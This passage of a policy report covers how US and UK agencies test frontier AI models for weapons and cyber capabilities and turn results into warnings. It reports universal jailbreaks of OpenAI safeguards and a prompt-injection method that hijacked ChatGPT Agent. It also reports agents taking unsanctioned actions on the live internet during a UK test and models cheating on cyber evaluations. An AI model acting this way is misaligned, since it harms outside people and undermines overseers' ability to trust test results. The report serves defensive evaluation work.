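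Meanwhile, CAISI, by now renamed CAISSI, was moving closer to the White House. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of its senior officials would transfer there to work under Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The same report said that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the center. If so, its chain of command had begun to change before the May agreements or the June order. In November, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

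Some people in the Associated Press report thought closeness to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Whichever side is right, a sector agency that sends the center a restricted threat model needs to know who will read it, and an unwritten reporting line makes that hard to find out. A formal transfer to the White House would at least let the agency decide whether to keep sharing on the new terms.

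The number of bodies kept growing. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department announced its own task force in November, to work with Clayton against foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse the technology. On 3 December, administration officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI safety accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor the safety of their models by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

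Auditors could also provide capability signals, but they may have no reason to contact a sector agency. Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, suggested in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* that auditors might report to company boards while government officials could still check compliance. If a board received the chemistry result in the example, its members would be no more able than the original tester to see why it mattered. The host of an exchange would need the right to receive such findings directly, and the companies would have to include it in the auditors' contracts.

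### Threats that the order leaves out

The classified test in Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking would stay below the threshold however dangerous its chemistry capabilities were, and the order's offer of early access would not apply to it. The order sets no test, deadline or decision-maker for chemical, biological or nuclear risks. Government testing for them depends mainly on CAISI's 2025 mandate, its agreements with developers, and TRAINS, whose remit includes all three. The Force can study biosecurity, but so far its reported task is to make recommendations.

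Starting with cyber threats has some merit. Mythos had just alarmed banks and utility companies, and cyber agencies see enough real attacks to judge what a new ability would change. Sixty days is also a short time to build even one classified test, so a single order covering four fields might have produced four poor ones.

Extending the order to the other threats would also require putting someone else in charge, because the NSA director is a poor choice to decide which chemistry results matter. The Energy Department could plausibly decide for nuclear threats, since it runs the weapons laboratories. No American agency is as obvious a choice for chemical and biological threats. NIH has biologists but does not track attackers, and the security agencies that do may have few people who have worked with pathogens. The president or Congress would have to choose an agency and probably fund it to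 hire specialists.

In the meantime, a developer that gives the NSA access to a model for cyber tests could let CAISI test the model's chemistry capabilities at the same time. The order allows coordination with other agencies "as appropriate" but does not require it. It also subjects the government's access to limits on use and disclosure, which might prevent an NSA tester from telling a chemical weapons specialist about a worrying result found by accident. The access agreement should explicitly permit testers to share such results.

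### Dividing the work between them

The best arrangement is probably a combination. The AI institute would obtain the models, run the tests and chair the group, because its agreements already cover every field and its staff know how to test. For each threat, one named agency would set the threshold before testing begins and decide what a result means. In the example, the institute would phone the chemical agency on the day of the answer, and the agency would have perhaps two days to say whether the step matters. A small clearinghouse could take reports from people outside the group.

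The American record only partly supports this. It shows that an institute can gain access to models and bring agencies together but still have little say in what follows, and that a president can give a security agency the decision in a single field. It does not show whether the NSA's decisions are good, because the threshold and the framework are both secret. The case for the combination therefore rests more on which body has which skills than on any measured success.

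A weakness of the combination is that nobody is in charge when the two sides disagree. The agency might find a result alarming while the institute thinks the test was flawed, and the developer might be planning to release the model the next morning. The NSA's sole authority avoids this problem for cyber threats. The remedy is to name one official in advance to settle such disputes within a fixed time, and to let the institute put its objection in writing. The official could ask the developer for a delay but could not require one under voluntary agreements.

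Some members of Congress have discussed moving the institute into the Energy, Defense or State Department instead. Transformer explains that Commerce's mission to promote economic growth could conflict with safety. Energy has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would be the most useful of the three for nuclear testing. But the export controls on Mythos suggest that a department can ignore its own institute, and moving the institute would not by itself make anyone listen. A fixed legal role seems more urgent. The bill that a House committee advanced in June would provide one and raise the center's funding to $20 million, though it would mostly let the center continue its current work. The bill also calls for a study of moving the center out of NIST.

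Without waiting for Congress, the members of a group like TRAINS can agree in writing on who sets each threshold, who may read a restricted result and how quickly each agency must answer. The agreement should name offices instead of people, because people may leave. It should also require the host to tell members about any change in its chain of command before they send it another restricted file.

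## Building model tests from domain knowledge

Once the members of an exchange agree who sets each threshold, someone has to build the tests the thresholds apply to. There is little official guidance on how to do this. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, whose draft was open for comment until March 2026, says consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government AI institutes, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two tasks where a sector agency has most to offer. But published biology tests and accounts of government testing contain enough detail to piece together a seven-step procedure.

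### From a scenario to a set of tasks

Building a test starts with choosing a threat scenario, which mostly means choosing an attacker. A state laboratory and a small group of extremists would ask a model very different questions. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I*, argue that earlier tests leaned towards sophisticated attackers, although unskilled ones are more likely to attempt an attack. A team that starts from the worst attack it can imagine will probably repeat this mistake, which it can avoid by writing a separate scenario for each type of attacker.

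Next, domain experts mark the steps that hold the attacker back. To make this possible, Ackerman and colleagues break a scenario into five levels. A category is a broad activity such as production, an element is one part of it, and a task is a specific job. A query is something an attacker might ask to do that job, and a prompt is the exact wording testers give the model. An expert can mark an obstacle at the task level, and testers can trace every prompt back to it.

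Scientists tend to mark scientific obstacles. They may overlook the difficulty of staying hidden or choosing a target, though these are also part of the attack and models can help a lot with them. Someone who has investigated real cases should therefore mark the list too. The marks will still be partly guesswork, since Ackerman and colleagues know of no test designer who has planned a biological attack. Two experts can mark the list separately, and where they disagree, the institute can test both of the steps they marked.

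The third step is to write the tasks. The most common error is to test textbook knowledge when the barrier is hands-on skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation, criticised WMDP, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, on these grounds because it thought many of the questions resembled a science quiz. Before accepting a question, the writer should ask the agency's expert whether a person who knew the answer would get past the barrier.

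A more practical kind of test gives the model tools and a task to complete. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) had models write code for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, and a program checked the code in a simulator. They then ran one model's code on a real robot with harmless DNA. After an assistant showed the model the error messages from its first attempts, its code produced the correct DNA in all three experiments. The model did better in the laboratory than in the simulator, probably because the assistant would not run a script until its errors were gone. Computer tests can therefore understate an ability. But the robot measures liquids accurately, which a person would need steady hands to do, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could teach a beginner to do the same work by hand.

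The overall score on a set of questions can also mislead. Ackerman and colleagues describe a model that fails 75% of the questions on practical skill but correctly answers the 25% that together explain one weapons task almost completely. Its low score would hide the result that matters most. Testers should also remove questions that a search engine answers just as well. In the project's second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (2025), Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues started with over 7,000 candidate questions and kept 1,010 after removing duplicates, weak questions and those that would not reveal uplift.

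Even good questions are useless if the model saw them in training, because it may remember the answers. *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (Bordoloi, 2026) describes a programme that NIST started in August 2026 to test models on unseen data in a sealed environment. The programme begins with image analysis, but a weapons test could use the same design. An agency should keep a second set of questions in reserve, since a developer's ordinary service may log every prompt the testers send.

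### Baselines and secrecy review

A model's score is hard to interpret until people have attempted the same tasks, so the fourth step is to set a human baseline. The organisers choose the participants and what help they get. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI wrote biology questions and marking guides with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens in national security work. It randomly assigned experts and novices to use the internet, the ordinary model or a version that did not refuse. Comparing the groups gives an estimate of uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) also compares novices who have a model with novices who have only the internet.

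Liu and colleagues instead recruited biologists with a doctorate or similar experience, allowed them up to five hours per task and paid them $200 for each one they finished. The experts spent 175 hours in total, and their average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1. The models beat the median expert on all three, but this doesn't establish that they are better biologists. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, from the organisation behind the test, warns that every task involved programming and that the experts fell behind most consistently on the programming. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, and some were probably more motivated than others. The baseline also doesn't represent an unskilled attacker. Trials with novices in a real laboratory come closer, though they are slow and expensive.

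The fifth step is a classification review. A reviewer who reads the questions one at a time may clear them all and miss that forty of the fifty concern the same step, which reveals that the agency considers that step decisive. The marking guide is usually more sensitive than the questions because it contains the right answers. The model's answers may also turn out to be secret, so before the test starts, the reviewer has to approve a place to store them. Involving the reviewer while the tasks are still drafts lets the writer replace a sensitive process with a harmless one that is difficult for the same reason.

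### Running the test and reading the answers

The sixth step is to run the tasks on a model with reduced safeguards. When Liu and colleagues tested released models, three of the leading ones refused every attempt at the most sensitive task. Government testers can ask for versions that answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both institutes versions ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. An exchange should test at least those two extremes, the unprotected version to measure the model's ability and the fully protected one to measure how much of that ability an ordinary user can reach.

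Models that can act on a network also need a properly sealed environment. UK AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times in 2026, and in 10 runs the AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model with its misuse filters switched off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and in October it reported changes to the security of its tests. An agency has good reason to ask about those changes before it lends an institute secret tasks.

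Finally, the experts interpret the result. Testers often skip this step because a percentage already looks like a finding. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that cheats can get full marks without having the skill. The researcher Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that checking only the final answer may not reveal cheating. Someone therefore has to read the steps the model took. Machines can do part of the marking, but Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* that their automatic marker needed more rigorous study before anyone could be sure how well it worked.

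The experts should spend most of their time on the hardest tasks. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in existing biology tests are no longer informative, and that recent improvement was concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter for real risks.

### The nuclear classifier

In the best-documented American case, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, used its secret knowledge to help build a safeguard. It began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that the work took place in a top-secret environment, apparently a first for an advanced model. After a year of testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about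 nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the company to see it.

Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Checking it was awkward because NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran these through the classifier, sent the results to NNSA to check the labels, then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

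Anthropic reports that the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of the whole set correctly. All its errors were therefore missed harmful prompts, which made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of the whole set. This implies that about 73% of the set was harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2), leaving roughly 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless prompts in general could still flag none in a sample of 80 about one time in twenty.

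Even a much lower false-alarm rate would matter in use, because almost every nuclear conversation is innocent. If 100,000 people discussed nuclear topics and ten of them meant harm, a classifier with the reported detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag nine or ten of those ten, along with about 1,000 innocent people. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of its live traffic, the false alarms included conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

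Anthropic says the classifier works well on live traffic but gives no error rates for that traffic. The test figures may also overstate its performance. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company used the artificial prompts for training as well as testing. Repeatedly adjusting a classifier to the same kind of prompt can raise its score without improving its performance on new ones. A new set of prompts written by NNSA staff who had not worked on the classifier would have been a better final check.

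### OpenAI's safeguards and agents

In May 2025, UK AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the testers' unusually broad access to unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with certain guardrails removed, the company's internal rules on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts. Specialists in biosecurity and red-teaming worked together to look for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat the safeguards on a whole class of forbidden requests.

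UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week until GPT-5's release in August. UK AISI would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and the testers would try again. The testers wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change software, enforce its rules differently and retrain some classifiers. By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Universal jailbreaks still existed, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

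That judgement applied to specific products in the summer of 2025. The next year, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This suggests that an agency should ask for a new test whenever the model or the field changes, though it does not undo the earlier improvement, because cyber safeguards differ from biological ones.

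In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, which operates websites and software on a user's behalf. CAISI's testers found two previously unknown flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. They later combined the flaws with a method of hijacking AI agents to take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and this attack succeeded about 50% of the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. A specialist in ordinary computer security might have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

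### Testing while the data stay confidential

UK AISI could do this work because OpenAI was willing to show it internal material. An agency with classified questions and a developer with a secret model may not trust each other that much. On 27 March 2026, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing across organisations without pooling their data. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test must stay confidential, for reasons including national security. The announcement reports no results, and its example is measuring workplace productivity rather than anything related to weapons.

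The project will use OpenMined's PySyft software, which lets researchers analyse private data without seeing or copying it, according to ExecutiveGov. In systems of this kind, the owner generally keeps the real data and provides a dummy version in the same format. A researcher writes a program that works on the dummy version and submits it to the owner, who checks it, runs it on the real data and releases the answer. For a weapons test, the agency could load its questions and the developer its model onto a sealed machine that neither can inspect. A program that both had approved would release only a score for each obstacle.

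A developer can still learn something from the score itself. Suppose an agency hands a developer 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, keeps the answers secret and returns only a total. The developer can change one answer at a time and see whether the total moves. After the first attempt, each question takes at most two more, so 201 attempts are enough to recover every answer. The agency can prevent this by limiting the attempts and rounding the scores, but the developer will still learn how well the model did and can notice which obstacles are scored separately. NNSA's list had the same limitation, since anyone who reads it learns which signs worry the agency.

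Sealing the test also hides problems, such as the developer loading a weaker model than the one it plans to sell, or the agency writing poor questions. This matters most at the last step, where an expert has to interpret answers that nobody is allowed to read. The developer and the agency would do better to let one cleared agency expert read a sample of the answers on the sealed machine, even though this would leak a little information.

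### Whether outsiders can trust a secret test

The same problem arises on a larger scale with fully classified tests, such as the cyber test that the NSA and its partners had to build under the June order. Secrecy stops developers from training on the questions and attackers from learning from them, but it also stops outsiders from finding faults. Anyone who reads the three tasks used by Liu and colleagues can see that they all require programming, and can give less weight to the comparison with human experts. If a classified test had the same fault, it might go unnoticed for years.

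How much a test's secrecy matters depends on who relies on the result. An agency whose experts wrote the tasks and read the answers can reasonably change its own plans without outside approval. A developer that has to delay a release, or a hospital that has to pay for new defences, has only the government's word. The government may also have an interest in the result, as a customer of the developer or a rival of the country that made the model. Such developers and hospitals should give a secret result some weight, but less than if independent specialists had examined the test.

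Partial publication could narrow the gap, although it would not show that the questions were good. The owner of the test can safely publish the type of attacker, the number of tasks, who set the human baseline, which tools the model had and how uncertain the scores are. The owner can also release old questions once they are harmless, and publish a digital fingerprint of the full test before the test is run, so that a cleared auditor can later confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results.

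To help outsiders judge the secret test, the testers could write a second, public set of tasks that requires the same skills but uses harmless material, then run both sets on the same ten models. If both sets rank the models in nearly the same order, outsiders have some reason to trust the secret one. If the rankings differ, the agency should explain why. NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) is the obvious American body to write the public set, because it leads the government's unclassified evaluations, but it would need permission to publish. Analysts told the Hindustan Times that such sharing was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control, though in late November CAISSI still listed an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released two weeks after the June order.

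## Turning a test result into a warning

After a test, an institute has scores, transcripts and its experts' opinions. Agency officials can do little with these until someone tells them what has changed, how sure the testers are and how much time is left. Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities is the most detailed public design for turning test results into warnings. O'Brien and colleagues developed it in 2024 after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry and research.

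### From finder to working group

The process begins with a finder, the person or team that discovers a worrying capability. This may be the developer's staff, a contractor who tests models, a government institute, or an independent researcher who notices something after release. The finder fills in a standard form and sends it to a coordinator, which acts as a clearinghouse. O'Brien and colleagues want the law to set a reporting deadline for developers, and they cite an American cyber law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report an incident.

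The form identifies the developer and the model and marks how sensitive the information is. Its main part is a full account of the tests for dangerous capabilities during training and before release, including the results, the size of the testing effort and the people involved. The developer also reports what it is doing about the risk and how much computing power it used to train the model. The coordinator can withhold details that defenders don't need, such as the testers' names.

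The coordinator's staff then check that the report is in the right category and rank it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest adapting a system that CISA uses for software flaws, which produces an instruction instead of a severity score. "Track" means the recipient should keep watching, "attend" means it should involve supervisors, and "act" means it should involve the agency's leaders. The staff choose mainly by asking how much the public could suffer and how easily someone could exploit the capability. They need to define answers such as "high" with rough numbers, because one official may take the word to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000.

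Each kind of threat would have a working group of defenders, and the coordinator would send the report to the whole group so that members know who else has it. The proposed leads are the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons, NNSA for nuclear and radiological weapons, and CISA for cyberattacks and for deception and manipulation. No existing agency is responsible for AI systems that escape human control, so the coordinator would handle those reports. The AI institute would belong to every group. Reports of a threat that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

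### Why a capability is harder to disclose than a software flaw

The design borrows from coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the usual way of handling a software flaw. A researcher privately tells the software's maker, the maker writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once customers have had time to install the patch. The flaw has to stay secret only until then, and usually only one company has to fix it.

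A developer can't patch a dangerous capability the way it would patch a software flaw. It can restrict access, strengthen safeguards or delay a release, but it can't stop another company from training a model with the same capability a few months later. Lasting protection depends on others, such as network operators who fix their systems or DNA suppliers who screen orders. They have to hear about the capability to prepare, but every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. O'Brien and colleagues accept that defenders gain time only while attackers don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

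The comparison works best when the capability is finding software flaws. In one of the proposal's invented scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, and CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies then use the model to find flaws in the infrastructure so that operators can patch them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves almost nothing with it. This outcome assumes, generously, that the flaws can be patched and that the hostile state takes a year to build its model.

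### The request to Congress and what came of it

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) proposed that Congress create the coordinator inside the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. BIS already received mandatory reports from developers under President Biden's Executive Order 14110. Under the proposal, Congress would write a reporting requirement into law for any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials could later change that threshold. Congress would also name a lead agency for each threat.

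The office would have 15 staff and $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. At 1,000 reports, each employee would handle about 67 a year, or a little more than one a week. That is enough time to sort the reports but not to repeat the tests behind them. The number of reports could grow quickly, since a company that fears punishment for staying silent may report everything.

Very little of this exists. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty that had made BIS the natural host. As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have created the office or a new reporting duty. TRAINS resembles the working groups, but its founding announcement did not name a lead agency for each threat. Executive Order 14409 provides something like early warning, but only for cyber capabilities and only if developers choose to take part. Kraprayoon and colleagues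 foresaw that Biden's order might be revoked and proposed voluntary agreements as a fallback. CAISI's agreements with developers are probably the closest existing version of that fallback.

The memo recommended starting with a "fire alarm", a small system that reacts to sudden jumps in ability, and moving to continuous monitoring if models became more dangerous. It described the models of 2024 as no immediate concern, but the results of 2026 have made that judgement out of date for cyberattacks.

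### What ten attempts can tell an agency

UK AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

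Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a success rate well above or below 30%. The exact 95% interval, roughly the range of rates that fit the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow it to between 21% and 40%. Running a hundred attempts would not be very expensive, since UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of one full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 at about $85.

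For many decisions, the extra precision would make no difference. If each attempt had only a 7% chance of success, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts unnoticed would still have about an even chance of getting through. At 30%, the chance would be 97%. An agency may therefore conclude that a model, once given access to a small and weakly defended network, can at least sometimes take it over without human help. The agency should no longer assume in its threat model that such an attack takes 20 hours of an expert's time.

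The agency cannot conclude that the model could break into 30% of company networks. All ten attempts were on the same network, so they show how much results vary by chance there, but not how much they would vary across networks. The simulation also had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert security staff and prevent the other nine.

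Failures need to be interpreted with the same care. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers that come before the industrial part. The test therefore showed almost nothing about the model's ability to attack the equipment itself, though an official at an electricity regulator might find the failure reassuring.

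Anthropic later supplied a newer version of the same model. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, with an interval of about 26% to 88%. This overlaps widely with the earlier version's interval. Given nine successes in 20 attempts across both versions, chance would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time if the versions were equally good. An official who reported that the model had become twice as dangerous would be going far beyond the data. Cooling Tower, which the newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts, provided better evidence of progress.

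The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result on The Last Ones. The same model then failed every attempt on Zero Energy, a simulated network with much stronger defences. Its success on the weak network therefore did not mean that it could defeat a strong one.

### Writing the warning

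The form in O'Brien and colleagues' proposal describes the model and the tests. A sector agency also needs to know which step of an attack has become easier, what the testers left out, and when ordinary attackers may have the same ability, but the form does not cover these. A short warning about the April result might have looked like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts |
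| Uncertainty | A success rate between 7% and 65% on this network, unknown on others |
| Previous best | No complete attack, and 16 of 32 steps on average |
| Conditions | Access to the network already gained, and no human directing the attack |
| Not tested | Networks with active defenders or defensive tools |
| Expected spread | Freely downloadable models from October 2026 to February 2027, if they trail by 6 to 10 months as in 2025 |
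| Question for the agency | Which defences rely on attackers being short of expert time? |

The last entry matters because the testers can't answer it, but an agency can, as a warning from December 2026 shows. UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, although nobody had planted a route for them to find. In a companion warning, Peter Haigh, a deputy chief technology officer at the NCSC, said the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", compromise some British company networks on their own, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

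Haigh could go beyond the test because the NCSC knows how British organisations run their networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many of theirs. He also said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' main protections for passwords, and a mistake in the network's router had given the models a better starting position than intended. An agency should also ask how many runs were not completed, and why.

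The warning is weaker on timing. Haigh said that freely downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, so they would likely have similar abilities "during 2027". OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and four to six months later is January to March 2027. A reader who sees only "during 2027" could reasonably plan for December. A warning should give the earliest plausible month as well as the likely period.

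### How early the warning has to come

An agency that waits until a capability is dangerous has no time to prepare, so it has to raise the alarm earlier. For cyberattacks, UK AISI's trends allow a rough calculation. The institute measures the length of the tasks that models can finish, based on how long a human expert would take. It requires an 80% success rate and allows each model 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle tasks of 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months.

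Suppose an agency needs six months to prepare, and the threat becomes critical when models can finish tasks of a certain length. If the length models can handle doubles every *D* months, then six months before that point they will be able to finish tasks 2<sup>−6/*D*</sup> times the critical length. That is about 41% of the critical length with a doubling time of 4.7 months, and about 59% with 8 months. If the critical length were ten hours, the agency would need its warning when models could finish tasks of 4.1 hours in the faster case and 5.9 hours in the slower one.

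An agency that chose the 59% line would get only three and a half months of warning if the length was actually doubling every 4.7 months. An agency that chose the 41% line would get just over ten months if the length was doubling every 8 months. Starting four months too early wastes some money and staff time, but starting late may leave networks open to attack, so the lower line is the better default.

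Estimates of the doubling time vary. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the research firm Lyptus, which put it at 5.7 months since 2024. UK AISI's own estimate ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months when it left individual models out of its data. The last row of the table uses an invented figure to show the effect of a much faster trend.

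| Doubling time | Warn at this share of the critical length | Time left after a warning at 41% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (UK AISI, November 2025) | 59% | 10.2 months |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus) | 48% | 7.3 months |
| 4.7 months (UK AISI, February 2026) | 41% | 6 months |
| 4.1 months (UK AISI's lowest estimate) | 36% | 5.2 months |
| 2.5 months (invented) | 19% | 3.2 months |

A faster trend is a real possibility. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded the 8-month and 4.7-month trends, and in May 2026 AISI could not say whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a new pace. It warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction. The formula also assumes smooth progress, but capability jumps with new releases. A single release could raise the best model's result from 30% to 110% of the critical length, and the agency would get no early warning.

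The measurements are also weakest for long tasks, where a warning would matter most. The institute's tests include only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. The longest takes 12 hours, so the tests cannot measure performance on longer tasks. If an agency's critical length is 20 hours, its 41% line falls at just over eight hours, where the estimate depends on those six tasks. An agency should ask for harder tests well before models reach its line, since building them takes time too.

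Checking a result and passing it on also takes time. If the institute and the coordinator need a month in total, an agency that wants six full months of warning has to set its line seven months ahead, which puts the line at 36% with the 4.7-month doubling time.

These calculations concern the most advanced models, which most attackers can't use freely. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute calls this gap preparation time for defenders, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or force its users to keep the safeguards.

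An agency that worries only about attackers with downloaded models can add this gap to its lead time. If the gap is four months, an agency that needs six months' notice needs the warning two months before the best closed model reaches the critical length, when that model is at about 74% of that length. If the gap is seven months, the agency could wait until a closed model reaches the critical length and still have a month to spare. Relying on the longer gap would be risky, though, because the gap has been shrinking, and the closed models that open ones matched in the July comparison all came out before the big jump in ability in April. Attackers may also jailbreak or steal a closed model without waiting for an open one.

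These numbers apply only to cyber security. An official who watches for chemical weapons can use the same formula, but would need a measured trend in chemistry.

### What false alarms cost

A lower warning threshold produces earlier warnings but also more false ones. In an invented example, an exchange receives evaluations of 200 models in one year, and 10 of the models have dangerous capabilities. The test is right 90% of the time, both for these models and for the rest. It flags 9 of the 10 dangerous models, but also 19 of the other 190. The agency therefore receives 28 alarms, about two-thirds of which are false.

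Alarms from the same test are more likely to be true when dangerous models are more common. If 100 of the 200 models had crossed the line, the test would give 90 true alarms and 10 false ones. The earliest warnings about a new capability are therefore likely to be the least reliable. Officials who dismiss the system after many false alarms in its first year may do so just as its warnings become more reliable.

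One remedy is to test every flagged model again. If the second test is also right 90% of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first, about 8 of the 9 true alarms and 2 of the 19 false ones will remain. Four alarms in five are then real, though the exchange misses two dangerous models instead of one. The second test helps less if it shares a fault with the first. For example, if half of the 19 false alarms came from questions that appeared in both tests, about 10 of them would remain. The second test should therefore come from a different team and use different tasks.

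Two competent teams may still disagree about what a model can do. In September 2026, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from the security company Irregular, reported that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems to conflict with Astra's perfect record on Zero Energy. The two results may both be right, because Zero Energy had no human defenders and lacked some common protections, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI puts a model in its most serious cyber category if, among other possibilities, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The company prepared to release Astra as a model at that level, while an agency that waited for every tester to agree would not have issued a warning.

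Graded warnings handle such disagreements better than a single alarm. The agency can give a first positive test a limited response, such as having an analyst check the threat model, and reserve the full response for a confirmed result. Suppose the limited response takes one week of staff time and the full response takes 20. Giving all 28 alarms the full response would take 560 weeks. Giving each one the limited response, and the full one only to the ten that the second test confirms, would take 228. The dangerous model that the second test wrongly cleared would still have received a week of staff time, and the agency could keep it on "track" until a third test.

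The right number of tests depends on the threat. Where a missed warning could lead to thousands of deaths, an agency may prefer to start moderately expensive preparations after one positive result and accept that most will prove unnecessary. Cyber agencies can usually wait a few days for a second test, especially as much of their advice to organisations is worth following anyway.

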